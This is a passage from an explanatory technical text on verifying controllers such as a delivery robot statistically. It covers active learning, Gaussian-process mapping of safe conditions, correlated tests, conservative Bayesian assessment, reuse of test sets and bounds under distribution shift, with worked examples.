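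Methods that discard classifiers risk losing the best one to a bad label. Their labels are also biased towards the situations the method found informative, as Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, so engineers can't freely reuse them for another classifier. The paper's alternative never discards a classifier. It gives each situation some probability of being labelled and weights each label by the inverse of that probability, as in importance sampling. The weighted labels give an unbiased estimate of any classifier's error, including one from a different family.

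This makes active learning and error estimation compatible, but finding a rare failure still takes many labels. Suppose the program is confident but wrong about 0.1% of situations, and it requests labels for 1% of the situations it is confident about. It will have to go through about 300,000 of those situations for a 95% chance of labelling one it is wrong about. That takes about 3,000 labels, as many as a random test would need.

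### How much active learning helps neural networks

Engineers who train neural networks usually request labels where the network is least certain, but the measured gains are modest. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) tested well-known methods on three sets of images, with up to 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 labels. They added 500 labels at a time, retrained a standard image classifier after each batch and repeated every experiment 20 times. Averaged over the batches, choosing images by active learning raised accuracy by only 1–4% over choosing them at random. Training on altered copies of the images, or starting from a network pretrained on other data, raised accuracy by up to 60% and in most cases required less computing.

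Active learning still helped after Werner and colleagues added the best of these other techniques. Three methods consistently beat random sampling by a statistically significant margin and performed almost equally well. Methods that choose a varied set of images without considering the network's uncertainty did not consistently beat random sampling.

Earlier studies disagree about whether active learning beats random sampling. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which random sampling beat most active strategies in 89% of experiments, and another in which an uncertainty-based strategy beat random sampling across many datasets. Gonsior and colleagues suspected that the experimental settings explained such contradictions, and compared more than 4.6 million combinations of them, covering 92 datasets and 28 strategies. They also cite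 a study which found that label noise significantly affected performance and that no strategy was more robust to it than the others.

These experiments measure average accuracy, which rare failures barely change. In one of the test sets that Werner and colleagues used, which has 6,000 images, a pocket of failures covering 0.1% of the images would contain six. A classifier that got all six wrong would lose a tenth of a percentage point. A method could therefore gain 4% in accuracy without finding the pocket, or find it with almost no gain in accuracy. The classes in these datasets were also about equally common, so the experiments provide little evidence about searching for an event that occurs once in 1,000 deliveries. They also don't cover problems with a few measurements and a simple border, where binary search works well.

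A company has good reason not to expect a network that picks its own training examples to replace 2,995 random checks with a dozen. A team with 4,000 checks could use about 1,000 on the situations where the network is least certain, fix the faults it finds, and keep 2,995 for a random test of the finished controller. Only the random test can support a claim that the failure probability p is below 1 in 1,000, and it has to come last because every repair changes the controller.

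## Choosing simulations to map safe operating conditions

Before the final random test, engineers can use active learning to map where a controller works. For the delivery robot, the inputs might be speed, load and pavement friction, and the map shows which combinations meet the specification. Each simulation can also return a safety margin, such as the closest distance to a pedestrian minus the required 0.5 metres. A small margin suggests that the combination is near the border between those that meet the specification and those that don't.

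### Simulating where the sign of the margin is least certain

Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, fit a Gaussian process to these margins. This is a statistical model that predicts the margin in every untested condition as a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the margins in two conditions are related. A common kernel is

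s² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the conditions, s is the standard deviation before any simulation, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far one result remains informative. If y lists the margins observed so far, K holds the kernel values between the simulated conditions, and k holds those between a new condition and each simulated one, the prediction is

μ = kᵀK⁻¹y and σ² = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k.

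The method has four steps:

1. Simulate 50 to 100 randomly chosen conditions and record the margins.
2. Fit the Gaussian process and calculate, for every other condition, the chance P that the margin is positive. This is the share of the bell curve above zero.
3. Simulate the condition where P is closest to one half.
4. Refit the model and repeat from step 3 until the simulation budget runs out.

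Quindlen and colleagues choose the simulation with the largest entropy, −P log₂P − (1−P) log₂(1−P), which is 1 when P is one half and 0 when the sign is certain. The invented predictions below show how this rule differs from two older ones.

| Condition | Predicted margin (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Chance of a positive margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, loaded, dry | 0.02 m | 0.01 m | 98% | 0.16 |
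| Medium speed, loaded, wet | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 69% | 0.89 |
| Slow, empty, wet leaves | 0.60 m | 0.40 m | 93% | 0.35 |

The entropy rule selects the second condition. Selecting the smallest predicted margin would give the first, where the answer is nearly certain, and selecting the largest standard deviation would give the third, where the robot is probably safe.

To refit the model less often, Quindlen and colleagues select five or ten conditions at a time and penalise similar ones, so that a batch doesn't cluster in one place. At each refit they re-estimate the length scales, one for each measurement. When they left the length scales at their initial guesses, prediction errors sometimes grew as they added simulations.

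The method was tested on three simulated systems, with 100 runs per system from different random starting sets. The table compares the method's errors with those of the largest-standard-deviation rule.

| System | Uncertain conditions | Grid points | Simulations | Misclassified conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller, within 1 unit of its reference path for 40 seconds | 2 | 40,401 | 350 | 24% fewer |
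| Same controller, three timed position requirements | 3 | 214,221 | 1,050 | 35% fewer |
| Aircraft autopilot, within 35 feet of its starting altitude during a turn | 4 | 937,692 | 500 | 37% fewer |

For the autopilot, the method made up to 50% fewer errors than random sampling and the smallest-margin rule with the same number of simulations. The "50% improvement" in the paper's abstract refers to this reduction in errors, not to a reduction in the simulations needed for the same accuracy.

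The autopilot map still misclassified just under 3% of conditions, which could be as many as 28,000 grid points. This percentage counts every grid point equally, so it does not measure the probability of failure or the error rate in ordinary use. Errors were much rarer where the model's confidence was above 95%, but the paper does not prove a bound on them. None of the three systems used a neural network trained from data. The adaptive controller estimates unknown parameters as it runs, and the autopilot came with a standard engineering toolbox.

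### Noisy simulations and pass-or-fail labels

With wind or sensor noise, a robot may pass one simulation and fail the next under the same conditions. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties*, therefore predict the chance of passing in each condition. Counting passes would take many runs per condition, so they run each chosen condition once and infer the chance from the margins by which the runs pass or fail. They assume that margins vary around each condition's mean in a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. For the next simulation, they choose the condition that would most reduce the uncertainty about the chance of passing.

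With an adaptive controller and 450 simulations, the new rule gave an average error in that chance 29–35% lower than three other rules did. For four drones watching fires in uncertain winds, the error was 10–20% lower. For the autopilot in turbulence, the new rule was only slightly better than picking the smallest predicted margin.

The bell curve also lets the model predict failures that nobody has observed. If the delivery robot's margin averages 0.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, the predicted failure probability is about 1 in 4,300. But if the robot overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, the true probability is more than four times as high, and nobody could tell from the margins in successful runs.

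Some checks give no safety margin because a reviewer can only label the result "safe" or "unsafe". *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, also by Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), trains a classifier on these labels and picks the simulations whose labels are expected to change it most. This version works for more systems, including those that people judge, but the tester needs a separate set of checks to assess how reliable its predictions are.

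### The guarantee in level-set estimation

Level-set estimation is the problem of finding where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, here a margin of zero. Its methods give each condition an interval from μ − bσ to μ + bσ. They classify a condition as safe if the whole interval is above the threshold and unsafe if it is all below. Otherwise the condition stays unclassified. The program continues until no unclassified conditions are left, so it can stop when the map is complete instead of when a budget runs out.

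A selection rule called straddle picks the condition with the largest value of bσ − |μ|, which is how far the condition's interval extends past the threshold on its shorter side. With b = 2, this rule would choose the third condition in the earlier table, because its interval runs from −0.2 to 1.4 metres. Straddle therefore explores unfamiliar conditions more than the entropy rule does.

The guarantee depends on how wide the intervals are. A value that follows a bell curve lies more than b standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−b²/2). To make the intervals hold for all N conditions and every round t at once, Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2021), in *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation*, set

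b² = 2 ln(Nπ²t²/(3δ)).

The chances of a wrong interval then add up to no more than δ/2. With 2,500 conditions and 95% confidence, b is about 6.8 in round 300, compared with 1.96 for a single interval.

This reasoning relies on a theorem that assumes the true function is a random draw from the chosen Gaussian process, with a known kernel and independent Gaussian noise of known size. The 95% therefore refers to functions that vary as the kernel implies. Nobody can confirm that a kernel is right for a neural network controller by inspecting the network. The failure-free bound for random tests needs no such assumption about the controller.

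### When the frequency of conditions is unknown

Inatsu and colleagues address a harder problem, in which engineers control some conditions but not others. For the delivery robot, they might set the speed limit x but not the friction w. They want to find every speed limit at which the robot is likely enough to meet its margin, but they don't know how often each level of friction will occur.

The solution is to consider every distribution of friction within a chosen distance of a reference distribution and use the worst. The measure is

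F(x) = the smallest value of Σ p(w) · 1[f(x, w) > h],

where f is the margin, h is the threshold, p ranges over the allowed distributions, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A speed limit is reliable if F(x) exceeds a required probability α.

Say a robot passes at a given speed limit in 96% of conditions under the reference distribution, and the absolute changes in probability must sum to less than 0.05. In the worst case, about 2.5 percentage points of probability move from safe friction levels to unsafe ones. F(x) is then about 93.5%, so the speed limit is reliable for α = 90% but not for α = 95%.

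The program calculates the lowest and highest possible F(x) from the intervals for f. It then picks the simulation expected to prove the most new speed limits reliable. If no single simulation is expected to prove any, it chooses using a measure of uncertainty instead. When the program finishes, the theorem gives a probability of at least 1−δ that every misclassified x has an F(x) within a chosen tolerance of α.

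A second theorem shows that the program finishes, but its upper limit on the number of simulations is far too large to plan with. For a 50-by-50 grid, a tolerance of 5% and 95% confidence, the limit is more than 10¹⁸. Inatsu and colleagues used at most 300 simulations in their experiments. They also set an accuracy parameter to zero, but the theorem requires it to be positive, so the theorem doesn't cover those runs.

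The experiments used four standard mathematical functions and an epidemic model, not a controller. On the functions, the new rules found the reliable set more accurately than existing ones. In the epidemic test, the goal was to find infection rates with an acceptable economic risk when the recovery rate was uncertain, and one of the new rules and an older one called MILE did best.

Choosing the next point to simulate can also take longer than simulating it. On one test function, a direct calculation took about 38 hours per choice, and mathematical shortcuts reduced this to just over a minute. If a simulator runs a delivery in ten seconds, even a minute per choice could cancel out the time saved by running fewer simulations.

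### Neural networks instead of a Gaussian process

*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2023) applies active learning to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) cites it as accepted for HSCC 2025, a conference on hybrid systems and control.

Three small neural networks replace the Gaussian process and predict a run's score from its starting state. The highest and lowest predictions form a band whose width measures uncertainty. Sherlock, a verification program, searches for the starting state where the band is widest. The tester then runs 200 simulations around that state and retrains the networks. Repeating this process 20 times brings the total to 4,200 simulations, including the initial 200. Sherlock then finds the lowest point of the band over the explored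 regions. That value minus a safety allowance is the claimed lower bound on the score.

Training penalises the square of any distance by which a score falls outside the band, plus β times the band's width. For a single distribution, raising the upper edge slightly from the best fit would add as much width penalty as it removes in overshoot penalty, so the average overshoot is β/2. The chance of an overshoot greater than λβ is then at most 1/(2λ), because a larger chance would push the average above β/2. The same holds at the lower edge, so a band widened by λβ on each side contains the score with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Dutta and colleagues use λ = 20, which gives 95%.

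The theorem extends this to a family of distributions in which a share 1−α of the starting states comes from a fixed mixture of the explored regions and the remaining share α can come from anywhere. It applies to networks that minimise the average penalty over the true distributions, and it does not account for the number of simulations. Real training uses a finite sample and may stop short of the best fit, so the 95% is not a confidence level derived from the 4,200 runs.

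Dutta and colleagues tested ten simulated robots, from a pendulum described by 4 numbers to a humanoid described by 47. They scored each run by its average reward per time step, which measures how well the robot does its task, not whether it is safe. In 20,000 new runs per robot, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole range, more than 99% of scores were above the claimed bound. A tester interested in only one fixed distribution would need far fewer simulations. After 59 random runs, the tester could be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs would score above the lowest score observed. The extra simulations are worthwhile only if the claim also holds for other distributions.

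There is only weak evidence that the bands stay reliable when the distribution of runs changes. Dutta and colleagues compared them with conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from the errors on a separate set of runs and requires new runs to come from the same distribution. After the distribution changed, the conformal intervals captured 91–100% of scores, depending on the robot, and fell below the 95% target for six of the ten robots. But they had also missed the target for some robots before the change, and their average coverage was about 95% both times, so the change was evidently too mild to show much about robustness. Dutta and colleagues' bands captured at least 99% of scores, partly because most of them were wider than the conformal intervals, including 35 times as wide for the simple pendulum.

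Other recent methods for learned controllers, including those of Tabbara and colleagues (2025) and Ma and colleagues (2025), still rely on independent random tests for their guarantees.

### Many dimensions and sudden failures

A Gaussian process uses each simulation result to predict results under nearby conditions, but each result covers a much smaller share of the space when more measurements are used to describe the conditions. If a result is informative over 40% of the range of each measurement, it covers 2.6% of the space with four measurements but only 0.01% with ten. Refitting also gets slower as simulations are added, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of simulations.

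Quindlen and colleagues acknowledge that standard Gaussian processes struggle with many dimensions, and suggest versions that add up simpler models or use approximations. Using a separate length scale for each measurement can help if most measurements hardly matter. Dutta and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten dimensions. Their networks produced bounds for 47 dimensions, but a network can't supply information about regions without simulations. A box that spans half the range of each measurement covers a sixteenth of a four-dimensional space, but less than one part in 100 trillion of a 47-dimensional one.

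Sudden failures are a problem even with one measurement. For example, the delivery robot might pass pedestrians with a margin of 0.7 metres when the sun is at 20 or 30 degrees, but its camera might fail at 25. With a length scale of 20 degrees and an initial standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a Gaussian process fitted to the results at 20 and 30 degrees predicts a margin of 0.72 metres at 25 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2 centimetres. A margin of zero is more than 30 standard deviations below that prediction, so the entropy rule would almost certainly choose other conditions to simulate, and the final map would mark 25 degrees as safe with near-total confidence.

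If a random simulation hits the failure, refitting will probably shorten the model's length scale because the margin changes so abruptly there. The model then becomes uncertain almost everywhere between simulations, and the tester needs to run many more. Using pass-or-fail labels removes the need for a smooth margin, but the classifier still has to interpolate between simulations, so it can miss the same small failure region.

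## When tests are not independent of one another

A final random test supports a claim about the failure probability p only if each rollout is drawn independently from the operating conditions. Rollouts often share something that makes them pass or fail together. This can happen even when the conditions stay the same, and 1,000 such rollouts can give less information about p than 100 independent ones.

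Suppose a tester runs the delivery robot 50 times in one courtyard. All 50 runs share the same paving, walls and lighting, so if the robot's camera works in one run, it will probably work in all of them. Consecutive miles on one car route also share weather, traffic and lane markings. A single simulator bug can affect thousands of results. If the simulator gives wet leaves the grip of dry concrete, the robot may pass every simulated run on wet leaves because of that one error.

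Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how software failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, and a machine's surroundings change gradually, so a machine that meets one such input may keep meeting them for a while. The first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely.

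Factory jobs that start from the state left by earlier jobs have a similar problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* calculates that a robot with a 95% success rate per job would complete 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Suppose instead that a misplaced crate ruins all 20 jobs in one shift out of 20, and every other shift goes perfectly. The success rate per job is still 95%, but a tester who watches five shifts has a 77% chance of seeing 100 successes in a row, compared with 0.6% if the jobs were independent.

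### What 1,000 rollouts at 20 sites are worth

Suppose a tester runs n rollouts in total, with m at each site. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and ρ the correlation between two results from the same site. Results from different sites are independent. When the tester adds up all the results, each rollout contributes σ² to the variance of the sum, plus ρσ² for each of the m−1 other rollouts at its site. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

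(σ²/n) × (1 + (m−1)ρ).

The average of n_eff independent tests would have a variance of σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m−1)ρ).

Suppose a robot is tested at 20 sites with 50 rollouts each, and the correlation between rollouts at the same site (ρ) is 0.3. Dividing the 1,000 rollouts by 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7 shows that they give about as much information as 64 independent ones. If the robot fails half the time, the 95% margin is about ±12 percentage points, instead of the ±3 that 1,000 independent rollouts would give.

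A correlation of 0.3 between rollouts at the same site is substantial. If the robot fails in 1% of rollouts overall and one rollout at a site has failed, another rollout at that site has a 31% chance of failing.

Running more rollouts at the same sites soon stops helping, because n_eff cannot exceed the number of sites divided by ρ. For 20 sites, that limit is 67. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on people's ratings of language models, derives the same limit for a single cluster. The tester gains much more by spreading the same 1,000 rollouts over more sites.

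| Sites | Rollouts at each | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

By this measure, a tester would need at least 900 sites to match the 2,995 clean rollouts that support a claim of p below 1 in 1,000, no matter how many times the robot ran at each site.

The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a clean record proves. Suppose the robot is unsafe at 14% of all sites and fails in a third of its rollouts there, so ρ is about 0.3 and p is about 4.7%. A random choice of 20 sites has a 5% chance of missing every unsafe one, so 1,000 clean rollouts can't rule this robot out. The rule of three gives nearly the same limit for 64 independent tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each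 cluster's failure rate comes from a smooth Beta distribution. With the same ρ, that model gives a limit of about 1.9%, so the limit depends on how failure rates are distributed across sites as well as on ρ.

Unequal numbers of rollouts per site reduce the effective sample size further. To account for this, *SIPO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. If 525 of the 1,000 rollouts are in the company's own yard and 25 are at each of 19 other sites, the overall average is as precise as one from about 12 independent tests. Weighting the 20 sites' failure rates equally raises this to about 61.

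Testers rarely know ρ. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore calls it safer to use the number of clusters as the main sample size when a claim is about new clusters. If a robot completes 50 rollouts at each of 20 randomly chosen sites without failing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it would fail at least once during a 50-rollout visit at fewer than 14% of sites.

### What to resample

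Statisticians often estimate the uncertainty of a failure rate with the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and records how much the rate varies. For a claim about new sites, the tester draws 20 sites from the original 20 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps all 50 rollouts from each chosen site, calculates the failure rate and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of those rates gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

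Resampling individual rollouts instead of whole sites would show only how much the result might vary if the robot went back to the same 20 sites. If a robot arm has grasped 30 objects ten times each, the tester must resample the objects to support a claim about new objects, and both objects and kitchens to support a claim about new objects in new kitchens. The bootstrap doesn't work when no rollout has failed, because every resample then gives a failure rate of zero. In that case, the tester can use the binomial limit, counting each site as one test.

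Comparisons between controllers also create dependence. Snyder and colleagues discuss tests in which every controller runs once in each randomly drawn scene. One way to get independent results for each controller is to keep only the result of one randomly chosen controller per scene. With three controllers and 300 scenes, this leaves about 100 results for each.

### Using only the beliefs an assessor can defend

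A test with no failures provides no information about whether failures would cluster, so the assessor needs other evidence. Bayesian inference can include that evidence, but it requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of values that p might take. Few engineers could justify such a prior, and with no failures the result depends heavily on it.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

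Let g be the developers' goal for p, c the assessor's confidence that they have met it, and ε the tolerance, which is larger than g. After n clean rollouts, the worst prior has only two values. It puts all of c exactly at g, because a better controller would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above ε, where an unacceptable controller is most likely to escape detection. The assessor's confidence that p is below ε is then

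c(1−g)ⁿ / (c(1−g)ⁿ + (1−c)(1−ε)ⁿ).

If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the delivery robot's p is at most 1 in 10,000, then 830 clean deliveries give 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. If the starting confidence is 10%, the assessor needs 5,710 clean deliveries. The usual failure-free test needs 2,995, but its 95% describes the test procedure rather than the assessor's confidence about p.

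Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this method to Kalra and Paddock's mileage argument, which required 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. Those 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the confidence comes from the evidence for the starting 90%. The method also becomes much stricter after a failure. To claim fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the more confident assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who starts with every value of p equally likely.

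### When a clean record lowers confidence

Those distances assume that what happens in one mile is independent of every other mile. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. They describe a series of tests with p and a second number, λ, which is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts. The chance of n clean tests is

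(1−p) × (1 − (1−λ)p/(1−p))ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose the delivery robot's p is 1 in 1,000 but λ is 0.9, so that failures come in bursts of ten on average. Its chance of completing 2,995 deliveries without a failure is 74%, compared with 5% if deliveries were independent. That chance falls to 5% only after about 30,000 deliveries. At the extreme, λ is 1 and every test has the same outcome, so more tests add no information after the first. A system with a p of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however many tests it runs.

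An assessor who doesn't know λ can instead state a probability φ that outcomes are positively correlated (λ > p). If φ is no more than 1−c, the worst prior assigns probability φ to a controller just above the tolerance whose tests all have the same outcome. This adds φ(1−ε) to the earlier fraction's denominator and changes (1−c) to (1−c−φ). The added term doesn't shrink as clean tests accumulate.

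For a car, Salako and Zhao use a tolerance of one death per 100 million miles and a goal 100 times lower. The table shows their result for an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal. The values of φ, 1% and 5%, are illustrative.

| Miles without a death | Confidence if miles are certainly independent | With a 1% doubt | With a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
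| 100 million | 96.0% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| 700 million | 99.99% | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| 10 billion | Over 99.99% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 40 billion | Over 99.99% | 62% | 25% |

With a 5% doubt, no amount of clean driving gives 95% confidence. Confidence also eventually falls as clean miles accumulate. Even a car that exactly meets the goal would be expected to have four deaths in 40 billion miles, so a perfect record over that distance starts to look more like a sign that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been unrepresentatively easy, or that the check may have missed real failures. In this example, the decline starts at around 700 million miles, so the ceiling on confidence matters more for most test programmes. To raise that ceiling, the assessor needs evidence against those explanations. For example, a tester could plant known failures among the recordings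 to see whether reviewers catch them.

Assuming independence does little harm in short tests, where doubting that assumption changes the assessor's confidence only slightly. The difference stays small over longer tests if the assessor starts with strong confidence in the claim. Suspecting negative correlation, in which failures tend to alternate with successes, has almost no effect on confidence after a record with no failures.

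A controller that might have no faults is another partial exception. If the assessor were 90% confident that p is exactly zero, clean miles would never lower that confidence. It would level off at 98.9% with a 1% doubt and 94.7% with a 5% doubt. Salako and Zhao think a simple nuclear protection system could plausibly be fault-free, but not driving software that relies on machine learning.

Even a small doubt about independence can matter when the controller can't be perfect. In one example, assuming independence, 100,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit on p of 4.7 in 100,000 with 99% confidence. Allowing a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated raises that limit to 1 in 10.

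A few failures can eventually increase confidence. If a car fails once and then succeeds many times in a row, its outcomes can't all be the same, so the most pessimistic explanation no longer fits. Confidence can then approach 100%, although each failure greatly increases the testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. This requires the assessor to start with enough confidence in the goal. If the doubt φ is at least as large as that initial confidence and the failures are isolated, the worst prior leaves no confidence in the claim, however long the test continues.

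In the two-number model, each result depends directly only on the one before it, and the strength of that dependence never changes, so the model can't represent a fault that returns every winter. Salako and Zhao treat it as a way to see how sensitive a claim is to the independence assumption.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the conservative method to the chance that the next m uses will all be free of failures. They return to assuming that tests are independent. If every value of p is equally likely at first, 4,602 clean uses give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. An assessor who states only how likely p is to be below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000 needs 46,861 clean uses for the same assurance, even though the three probabilities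 match the same uniform prior. The worst prior puts nearly all its probability at a p of about 1 in 4,200, which is still the most likely value after all those clean uses.

### Reusing a fixed set of tests

Developers can also make results dependent by running the same tests repeatedly. Suppose a controller with a p of 1% faces 2,995 randomly chosen scenarios and fails about 30. The developers then add a special rule for each of those exact cases. The next version passes all 2,995, which would normally support a claim that p is below 1 in 1,000. But the rules rarely apply to new scenarios, so p is still about 1%.

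The earlier correction for testing K controllers, n ≈ ln(K/δ)/ε, requires the company to choose all K controllers before testing begins. Here, each version depends on the previous version's test results. The formula still works if K counts every version the developers might have produced in response to any feedback they could have received, so K grows as the feedback becomes more informative.

Suppose an independent tester keeps the scenarios secret and tells the developers only whether a version passed with no failures. The developers may make up to ten attempts and must stop at the first pass. Every result before that is "fail", so there is only one possible version at each attempt, and K is 10. The table shows how many tests are needed to claim that p is below 1 in 1,000, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim across all ten attempts.

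| What developers learn after each attempt | Scenarios needed for ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 5,296, reused each time |
| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | About 9,900, reused each time |
| The number of failures | About 107,000, reused each time |
| Which scenarios failed | No number is enough |
| Anything, with a fresh set for every attempt | 52,960 in total |

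Secrecy therefore requires 2,301 more scenarios than a single test, which needs 2,995. Telling developers the exact number of failures requires about twice as many scenarios in total as drawing a new set each time, at least under this worst-case calculation. Drawing new sets also lets developers study every scenario in the old set and use it for training once a version fails.

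## What a change of operating conditions does to a tested failure rate

Suppose a company tests a delivery robot in an office building. The robot completes 3,000 independently drawn deliveries without a failure, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 0.1%. The floor was wet in 1% of those deliveries. The company then moves the robot to a fish market, where the floor is wet in 20% of deliveries. The claim still holds for the office, but p in the market could be about 2%. Statisticians call a difference between the test distribution and the distribution in use a distribution shift.

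### What can change, and what a log can show

Moving to the market changes how often the robot meets situations it was tested in. Testing included both wet and dry floors, but wet floors are now 20 times as common. The company can measure this change without new safety checks, because a moisture sensor can record how often the floor is wet and nobody has to judge what the robot did. A log of 100 market deliveries would include about 20 on wet floors, compared with about one in the office.

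The market may also contain situations that never occurred in testing, such as crushed ice on the floor. A log can reveal these if it records the new feature, for example a floor temperature below any in the tests, but it can't show whether the robot handles ice safely.

How often the robot fails in a given situation can change too. If the market's cleaners use a soap that makes wet floors more slippery, the robot may start to fail on floors that look the same in the log as the office's wet floors. Only new checks of the robot's behaviour can reveal this. In *L1-DRAC*, Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) list several sources of distribution shift, including inaccurate simulators and different starting conditions. They suggest the most significant may be errors in the model of how the machine moves, which change the outcome even when the situation is the same.

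Whether a change in conditions counts as an untested situation depends on what the log records. If the log recorded soap as well as water, a soapy floor would count as untested, and the company would know that in advance. More detailed logs reveal more changes without new checks, but they also leave fewer past tests for each combination of features.

### How far the failure rate can move

Let T(x) be the probability of situation x in testing, U(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the chance that the robot fails in it. The two failure probabilities are then

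p_test = Σ T(x) f(x) and p_use = Σ U(x) f(x).

The simplest measure of the shift is the total-variation distance, d = ½ Σ |U(x) − T(x)|, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the market, 19% of deliveries have moved from dry floors to wet ones, so d is 0.19. The difference between the failure probabilities is Σ (U(x) − T(x)) f(x). Since f(x) is never more than 1, this sum can't exceed the total of the positive differences, which is d. Therefore

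p_use ≤ p_test + d.

For the market, this gives 0.1% + 19% = 19.1%.

Even a small d can push the failure rate in use far above a strict limit met in testing. If p is below 0.001 in testing and d is 0.01, p in use could be 0.011, or 11 times the claimed limit. This would happen if the robot always failed in the 1% of situations that had become more common. More testing under the old conditions couldn't lower the bound below 0.01, even if p_test were zero.

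The second bound uses the density ratio, w(x) = U(x)/T(x), which is how many times more likely a situation is in use than it was in testing. If w(x) is never more than M, then p_use = Σ T(x) w(x) f(x), and so

p_use ≤ M × p_test.

The ratio is 20 for wet floors and about 0.81 for dry ones, so M is 20 and p in the market is at most 2%.

That figure is close to the real worst case. Only about 30 of the 3,000 tests were on wet floors, and a robot that fails 9.5% of the time on wet floors has a 5% chance of passing 30 such tests (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it never fails on dry floors, it has the same 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, yet it would fail in 1.9% of market deliveries.

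The third bound uses the chi-square distance, χ² = Σ T(x)(w(x) − 1)², which averages the squared change in the ratio instead of taking its maximum. The average of w(x) − 1 under the test distribution is zero, so subtracting the constant p_test from f(x) doesn't change the following sum:

p_use − p_test = Σ T(x)(w(x) − 1)(f(x) − p_test).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of χ² times the variance of f. That variance is no more than p_test(1 − p_test), which gives

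p_use ≤ p_test + √(χ² × p_test(1 − p_test)).

In the market, χ² is about 3.65 and the chi-square bound is 6.1%, worse than the density-ratio bound. It is more useful when a few very rare situations have become much more common. Suppose the company instead moves the robot to a hotel, where carpet accounts for 30% of deliveries, up from 20%, and a power cut occurs in 1 in 10,000 deliveries, up from one in a million. The power cuts alone raise M to 100 but hardly affect χ², which is about 0.07.

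| Bound on p in use, if p in testing is below 0.1% | Fish market | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| Density ratio | 2.0% | 10% |
| Chi-square | 6.1% | 0.95% |

The tester can also combine bounds. In the hotel, power cuts add at most 0.01 percentage points to p, even if the robot fails in all of them. No other ratio is above 1.5, so p is at most about 0.16%.

For a situation that never occurred in testing, T(x) is zero, so the density ratio and χ² are infinite and only the total-variation bound still works. If 2% of market deliveries involve ice, and testing included none, ice can add up to 2 percentage points to p. If a random sample of 2,995 market deliveries contains no untested situations, then with 95% confidence such situations make up less than 0.1% of deliveries. This estimate doesn't require anyone to check how the robot behaved in the sampled deliveries.

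All three bounds assume that f(x) stays the same, so they don't cover the slippery soap. They would cover it if x described the whole rollout, including whether the robot failed, but then the company couldn't measure the shift from a log of floors.

### Reweighting the old tests

The tester can reuse the office tests by weighting each result by its density ratio, as in importance sampling. One wet failure would then add 0.67 percentage points to the estimated failure rate in the market, compared with 0.03 for a dry failure.

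Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 3,000² / (30 × 20² + 2,970 × 0.808²) ≈ 646.

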